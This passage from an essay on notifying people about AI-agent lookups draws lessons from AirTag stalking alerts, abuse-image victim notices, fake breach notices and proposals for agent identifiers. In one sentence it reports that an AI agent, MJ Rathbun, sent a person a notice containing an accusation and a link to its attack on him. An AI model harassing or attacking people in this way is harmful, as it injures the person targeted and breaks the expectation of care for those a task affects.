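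The notices have practical value. A victim can tell the court how the crime has affected her, and since 2018 federal law has set minimum restitution at $3,000 from each person convicted of trafficking in her images, which legally includes possessing them. She can't easily claim restitution if she doesn't know about the case.

Being notified can be a heavy burden. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court described a woman who had seemed to be recovering from childhood abuse until, at 17, she learned that images of it were circulating online. The Court accepted that this knowledge had renewed her trauma, and estimated that thousands of people had possessed the images. In 2019 *The New York Times* interviewed two sisters whose images had appeared in more than 130 investigations the year before, so a notice for each investigation would have meant a letter about every three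 days.

Researchers have studied the effects of the images more than the effects of the letters. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection surveyed 150 survivors and reported in 2017 that nearly 70% worried about someone recognising them from the recordings. Thirty said they had been recognised. For someone with that fear, news of an offender who lives nearby could be useful, while news of one 2,000 miles away may bring only distress. Survivors who must accept or refuse all notices can't choose to receive only the useful ones, but a lawyer who reads the notices first can pass those on.

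AI adds to this problem. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, reported in 2023 that offenders were using AI models to generate new images of real victims. American notices follow criminal cases, so finding a thousand new files on one suspect's computer does not necessarily lead to a thousand letters. But if the technology leads to more prosecutions, survivors who have chosen to receive notices will get more of them, including some about generated images of events that never happened.

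Those survivors can make that choice because they already know that images exist. If a stranger has turned a woman's holiday photo into pornography and she doesn't know, she hasn't had that choice, and asking whether she wants to know would reveal that there is something to know. If nobody tells her, she is spared the distress, but she also can't make the request that starts the 48 hours.

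## How can a notice reach the right person without doing harm?

A Bluetooth tracker such as Apple's AirTag is little bigger than a coin and helps people find lost keys and luggage. A man can also hide one in a woman's car and follow her from his phone. Apple and Google therefore make phones warn people when an unknown tag is travelling with them. The warning can reach people who don't own a tag, and their phones can give it without telling anyone their names or addresses.

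Nobody can simply copy tracker alerts for AI agents, because an agent that researches Joan Pell never comes near her phone. But tracker alerts have been in use since 2021, and experience with stalkers, thieves and false alarms has shown where they fail.

### How a phone detects a stranger's tag

An AirTag broadcasts a short Bluetooth signal because it can't work out its own position or connect to the internet. When the tag is away from its owner's phone, the signal marks it as "separated", and passing phones that pick up the signal report the tag's location to a shared network. The owner then gets the location from the network. Apple's phones encrypt these reports so that only the owner can read them.

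Detection uses the same signal. Suppose Pell's former husband tapes a tag under her car. Her phone picks up the signal outside her flat, at the supermarket and at work. It detects that the same separated tag has moved with her and shows an alert. She can see on a map where the tag has been and make it play a sound. The phone needs only its own list of the signals it has received, so no company has to keep a central list of who was near whom.

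This works only if the phone can recognise the tag each time, which creates a privacy problem for the tag's owner. If a tag always broadcast the same identifier, anyone with a few Bluetooth receivers could follow the person carrying it, so tags change their identifiers. A tag near its owner does this every 15 to 30 minutes, according to *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF. A tag separated from its owner may keep the same identifier for 24 hours, which gives a stranger's phone time to notice it.

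Eldridge and colleagues have designed a way to change a tag's identifier every 60 seconds without preventing phones from detecting the tag. Each broadcast carries a fragment of a secret that identifies the tag. A phone that travels with the tag collects enough fragments to reconstruct the secret, while one that only passes by collects too few. Researchers still have to check how well this works when many tags are nearby.

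### Late, missing and silenced alerts

By May 2026 Apple faced more than 30 lawsuits from people who say someone stalked them with an AirTag, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026). The plaintiffs complain that alerts take four to eight hours to arrive, and originally took 72. *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023) found that tags could locate half of a person's movements to within 10 metres after a delay of only an hour. A man who hides a tag in the morning could therefore reach a woman's new home before her phone warns her. The alert may still help her find the tag, but he would already know her address.

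Some people say they got no alert at all. Sellers (2026), in *Oregon woman sues Apple over ‘AirTag stalking claims*, describes a suit by an iPhone owner who alleges that her former boyfriend taped an AirTag under her car and that Apple never warned her. Apple argues that such suits try to hold it responsible for other people's crimes. It also points out that it has shortened the time before an AirTag separated from its owner makes a sound.

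That sound matters most to people without a suitable phone, but a stalker can disable it. In September 2026 an accessory maker, ElevationLab, announced a $9.99 "AirTag Silencer", a pin that destroys the speaker when tapped with a hammer. Six Colors' *Silencing AirTags enables stalkers and domestic violence* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Casey Hopkins, who wanted to keep the sound from alerting bicycle thieves. He argued that phones would still show alerts and that most of the roughly 200 million AirTags in use only track their owners' belongings. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answered that a tracker that doesn't alert a thief can also follow a person unnoticed. *ElevationLab pulls AirTag Silencer after backlash over stalking concerns* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the company withdrew the product about two weeks after announcing it.

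Galperin has the better argument. A thief and a stalking victim are both moving with a tag they don't own, so any design that avoids alerting the thief also fails to alert the victim, and a person's safety matters more than a stolen bicycle. Misuse isn't very rare. In New South Wales, a crime commission examined about 3,000 people who had bought tracking devices and found that a quarter had a history of domestic violence. *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025) cites a study reporting that over 40% of stalking victims had been tracked with tags. That study drew partly on data from an app that detects trackers, though, and people who install such an app aren't typical.

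Tile, another tag maker, tried to satisfy both sides with an anti-theft mode, which lets owners hide their tags from Tile's own scanning feature if they scan an identity document and send a selfie. Delano and colleagues object that knowing the owner's identity helps only if the victim finds the tag, which the mode makes less likely.

An industry-wide standard could at least make all tags and phones follow the same rules, but progress has been slow. Ledvina, Lazarov and colleagues (2024) last revised the draft rules for tags, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers Accessory Protocol*, in November 2024. The IETF working group's document list, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*, showed this draft and the one for phones as expired in spring 2026. The threat model published in August still refers to those versions.

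### Finding the person without collecting more data

A tracker alert goes to whoever is carrying the phone, but someone who wants to notify Pell about an agent first has to find her. Notifying the 2,000 people the recruiter's agent profiled could mean adding a home or email address to each person's file, which already holds too much about them.

A better way is to let a website deliver the message. The forum where Pell once posted has her email address. The logistics company could give the forum a short notice for her username, and the forum could forward it without revealing the address. The notice should leave out her score so the forum doesn't learn it. This method doesn't work for sources without accounts, such as a bankruptcy register, and the forum still learns that somebody has researched her.

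Pell's phone could detect the research for itself, as it detects a tag, if companies published scrambled lists of everyone their agents had looked up. Her phone would download the lists and search for her. But a computer scrambles the same name the same way each time, so her former husband could scramble "Joan Pell" and her date of birth and search too. Tags avoid this problem because their identifiers are random and mean nothing to someone who hasn't been near them, but there seems to be no equivalent for a name on a web page.

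### The wrong Joan Pell, or the wrong person at home

In one scenario that Delano and colleagues built from reports of real cases, a parent who has fled an abusive partner meets him at a playground to see their children, who have been living with him. Two days later he pounds on the door of the parent's new flat, which he found by hiding a tracking tag on one of the children. In a case like this, the alert about the tag may appear on the phone of a child who doesn't understand it.

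A different problem arises when someone lives with the person tracking them. A tag triggers no alert while it is near its owner, because otherwise family members' keys would constantly set off alerts on each other's phones. This exemption helps a man who tracks the woman he lives with. He may also read any alert before she does. In a 2018 study cited by Delano and colleagues, 72% of survivors of partner abuse said that the abuser had forced or pressured them to share passwords. Delano and colleagues suggest letting people see recent alerts by logging in from another device, such as a computer at a domestic violence service.

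A notice about an AI agent can reach the wrong person in the same household or a different person with the same name. The best remedy is to send it in two steps. The first message gives almost no detail: "A company may have used an AI system to look you up. Your reference is 4471." To see more, the recipient has to show that she controls an account or address that the agent found.

Have I Been Pwned already does something like this for leaked data. Anyone can type in an email address and see most of the breaches that exposed it. For sensitive breaches, such as the 2015 leak from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, the service shows the result only to someone who has proved they own the address.

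Two steps don't fully solve the problem of a profile that mixes two people, because Pell has to see the other woman's bankruptcy to say that it isn't hers. The company could show her the year and the court, which are public, and leave out the other woman's address.

### Giving away the searcher

Most tags near a stranger are there by accident, because the owner left a bag on a train or is sitting in the next seat. Delano and colleagues therefore want phones to show only part of the owner's contact details, such as the last two digits of a phone number or an address in the form b\*\*@i\*\*\*.com.

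Showing two digits of the tag owner's number can confirm a victim's suspicion without exposing an innocent owner to everyone nearby, because a stranger learns almost nothing from two digits. Suppose Pell thinks there is a 50% chance that the tag in her car belongs to her former husband. If it is his, the digits will match his number. If it isn't, they will still match by chance one time in 100. A match therefore raises the chance that the tag is his to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 99%. The police can then ask the manufacturer for the rest of the owner's number, using the tag's serial number.

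A notice about an agent could use this method, but only where the recipient is the one at risk. If a woman has been checking on a violent man, he would know from two digits that it was her. Organisations need this protection less. A notice to Pell can name the logistics company in full and leave out the recruiter, whom the company can identify from its own records.

### Fake notices

In 2017 Equifax, an American credit bureau, lost data on more than 140 million people and set up a separate website for them, equifaxsecurity2017.com. A software developer, Nick Sweeting, copied the site at an address with two words swapped, to show how easily criminals could do the same. Equifax's Twitter account then sent customers to his copy several times.

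Notices about AI agents would be even easier to imitate. "An AI agent has compiled a file on you. Click here to see it" is alarming and plausible, and Pell has no way of knowing whether it is true. A fraudster's agent could make it more convincing by quoting a line from her real forum posts.

A genuine notice should therefore contain no link and ask for nothing. Pell would look up the company's address herself and enter her reference number there. She would still have to check that the company exists. A secure mailbox that verifies senders, like those that deliver Swedish credit notices, protects her better than email, as long as real notices never arrive any other way.

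A real notice can also carry a hostile message. Some systems show a message from the owner to anyone who finds a lost tag. Delano and colleagues want that text to be preset because an owner could use it for harassment. The same rule would suit AI agents. The agent MJ Rathbun sent Scott Shambaugh a notice that included an accusation and a link to its attack on him. A preset form would have allowed only the sender, the subject and a contact address.

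### Too many alerts

Suppose that AI agents look up private individuals a million times a day, and that one lookup in 10,000 is abusive, or 100 a day. Developers could notify people of every lookup, or only of the 1% that software flags as suspicious. In this example, the flagged lookups include 80 of the 100 abusive ones.

| | Alert on every lookup | Alert on the flagged 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
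| Abusive lookups exposed | 100 | 80 |
| Abusive lookups missed | 0 | 20 |
| Alerts for each abusive lookup exposed | 10,000 | 125 |

These figures assume that people read every alert. If they read half of the alerts when only flagged cases trigger them, but only 5% when everything does and almost every alert is pointless, flagging exposes 40 cases a day and alerting on everything exposes five. Alerting on everything exposes more cases only if people read those alerts more than 80% as often as flagged ones.

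Even with flagging, 9,920 of the 10,000 alerts are false alarms. A message worded as a stalker warning would frighten thousands of people for nothing. Delano and colleagues propose matching the wording to the evidence. A phone would score each tag by how long it stays close, how closely its movements match the person's, how many places it appears in, and whether those places are private. A low score would produce a mild note that an unfamiliar tag was briefly nearby, and a high score would produce an urgent warning.

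For agents, suspicious signs might include repeatedly looking up the same private person over several weeks, especially her address and daily routine. A recruiter who looks Pell up once is more like a stranger whose tracking tag is on the same bus. But a woman who checks every week whether a violent man has moved closer shows the same pattern as a stalker, so automatic alerts would eventually tell him about her.

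Trained staff should review flagged cases before anyone gets a message. At five minutes each, 10,000 cases would take 833 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 104 people. Reviewing all one million lookups in a day would take more than 10,000 people. The software would still have to examine every lookup to find the suspicious ones, and it would miss agents that run on people's own computers.

### People who would rather not know

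Asking a woman whether she wants to hear about a fake image of herself would reveal that one exists. A company could avoid this by asking everyone in advance, when they set up a mailbox or social media account. Each person could choose to hear about such an image themselves, have someone they name hear about it first, or not hear at all.

Someone may want every possible warning during a dangerous month and fewer later, when false alarms make her anxious, so Delano and colleagues want people to be able to adjust how easily a tag sets off an alert. Phones should also let people silence alerts for a relative's tag, but the alerts should resume after a while.

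An abuser can also use a setting that turns off notices. AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026) reports a suit against Apple over alerts that someone switched off with an iPhone's passcode. An opt-out should expire unless the person renews it, and any change to the setting should trigger a message to a second address she chose earlier, since someone else may control her phone.

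### Identifiers for AI agents

Even without a notice, Pell may come across something odd, such as a strange email, and want to know who is behind it. Number plates solve this problem for cars. A witness can write down the number without learning who is driving, and the police can look it up.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out a similar idea in *Visibility into AI Agents*, when agents still struggled with simple tasks. Deployers would attach an identifier to an agent's messages and website requests. The identifier might show only that an AI agent was involved, or it might point to a particular agent and could then lead to an "agent card" with details such as its user, developer and deployer. Deployers and the services that agents use would also keep activity logs. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warned that companies or governments could use these records to spy on users, and suggested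 that investigators should see only as much as they need.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on privacy for the person or company behind an agent. Its "identity binding" links an agent to a person or company whose identity has been verified, but the link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The paper also proposes incident reporting systems through which people and other agents could report harm.

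These proposals differ in how much they would help Pell find the responsible party:

| Measure | What Pell could do with it |
|---|---|
| Label that shows only that an AI was involved | Nothing, beyond knowing that it was an AI |
| Identifier for one particular agent | Quote it to someone who can look it up |
| Activity log kept by the deployer | Nothing directly, but an investigator could check her account against it |
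| Incident channel | Report the harm without knowing who caused it |
| Identity held by an intermediary | Learn the name, or have the intermediary act on it |

A non-user would need an identifier she can see, a place to report it, and an intermediary that must answer her. The 2025 paper leaves open who may ask the intermediary for a name. If only the police and large companies may ask, the system will do little to help non-users.

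Parts of this already exist, mostly to help websites. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it had the agent sign its web requests with a secret key. Websites can check the signature against OpenAI's public key. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST asked for comments on how organisations should identify AI agents and control what they may do. Pell's old forum could learn from such a signature that an OpenAI agent had visited, but not who had sent it. OpenAI would know the account, but Pell would have to learn of the visit from the forum and then persuade OpenAI to act.

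**Forged identifiers.** If an identifier is only a line of text at the end of an email, a fraudster can copy the logistics company's identifier and Pell will blame the company. A signature covering the message, the recipient and the time prevents this, because it fails verification if someone copies it to another message. It doesn't help if a thief has stolen the signing key, so before naming anyone, the intermediary should check whether the company's log shows a message to Pell at that time. If it doesn't, the intermediary should suspend the identifier and investigate. The company must not be able to edit the log, or it could erase the entry for a message it sent and claim that someone stole its key.

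The organizations that vouch for agents may also do it badly. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, now TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

**Missing identifiers.** People who run agents on their own computers can leave out the identifier. A website may refuse visitors without one, but it can't easily tell an unlabelled agent from ordinary software or a person. Incident reports may be the only trace of such agents, and those reports may give investigators no leads. A message without an identifier, like one without an AI label, may also seem more likely to come from a person, so email programs should mark its sender as unknown.

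Incident channels can also fail through overuse. Agents can write convincing complaints in any quantity, so an attacker could bury a real report under thousands of false ones. Requiring everyone to prove their identity will deter some of the frightened people the channel is meant for. It would be better to accept anonymous reports and deal first with those that include a valid identifier.

### Five ways to deliver a notice

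| Design | Cost | Main risk | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Almost nothing by email, much more by post | It reaches the wrong person or looks like fraud | An organisation that already has a working address |
| Mailbox the person checks | High to set up, low for each notice | She never looks, or someone who has her password does | Detailed notices from many senders |
| Public register | Low | Her employer and former husband can read it too | Descriptions of systems, without the names of the people affected |
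| Delayed notice | Low, but someone must store it and send it on time | It arrives too late to prevent harm, or the sender keeps postponing it | Investigations that a notice would defeat |
| Trusted intermediary | High, because people must judge each case | It holds a very sensitive file and may fail to pass on a warning | Suspected abuse by a private user |

These designs work better in combination. A mailbox is not much use if Pell has to remember to check it, as Estonia's Data Tracker shows. A text message containing only "You have a new notice" can prompt her to check it without revealing anything to whoever picks up her phone. The company can put her profile and score in the mailbox, where a namesake can't open them. People without an electronic identity would need a letter or an office they could visit.

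A public register could list the logistics company, its hiring agent and a contact address, so that people who suspect they were affected know where to ask. It shouldn't list the 2,000 candidates, because a current employer could search it to find out which of its staff had attracted a recruiter's interest.

A delayed notice needs a fixed release date. An employer that decides each month whether to tell a worker about an investigation could put off the message indefinitely. If the mailbox service already holds the notice and will release it on 1 March, the employer has to ask someone independent for more time, and the worker gets the notice even if the employer forgets.

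An intermediary is the best choice when a message could put someone in danger. Staff at a domestic violence service can ask a woman whether it is safe to talk before they mention a search, then help her plan what to do next. They can also advise her whether to keep or destroy a tracking tag. Delano and colleagues warn that destroying it may remove evidence and provoke the person who planted it. An automatic alert can include the same advice, but she may read it while that person is in the room.
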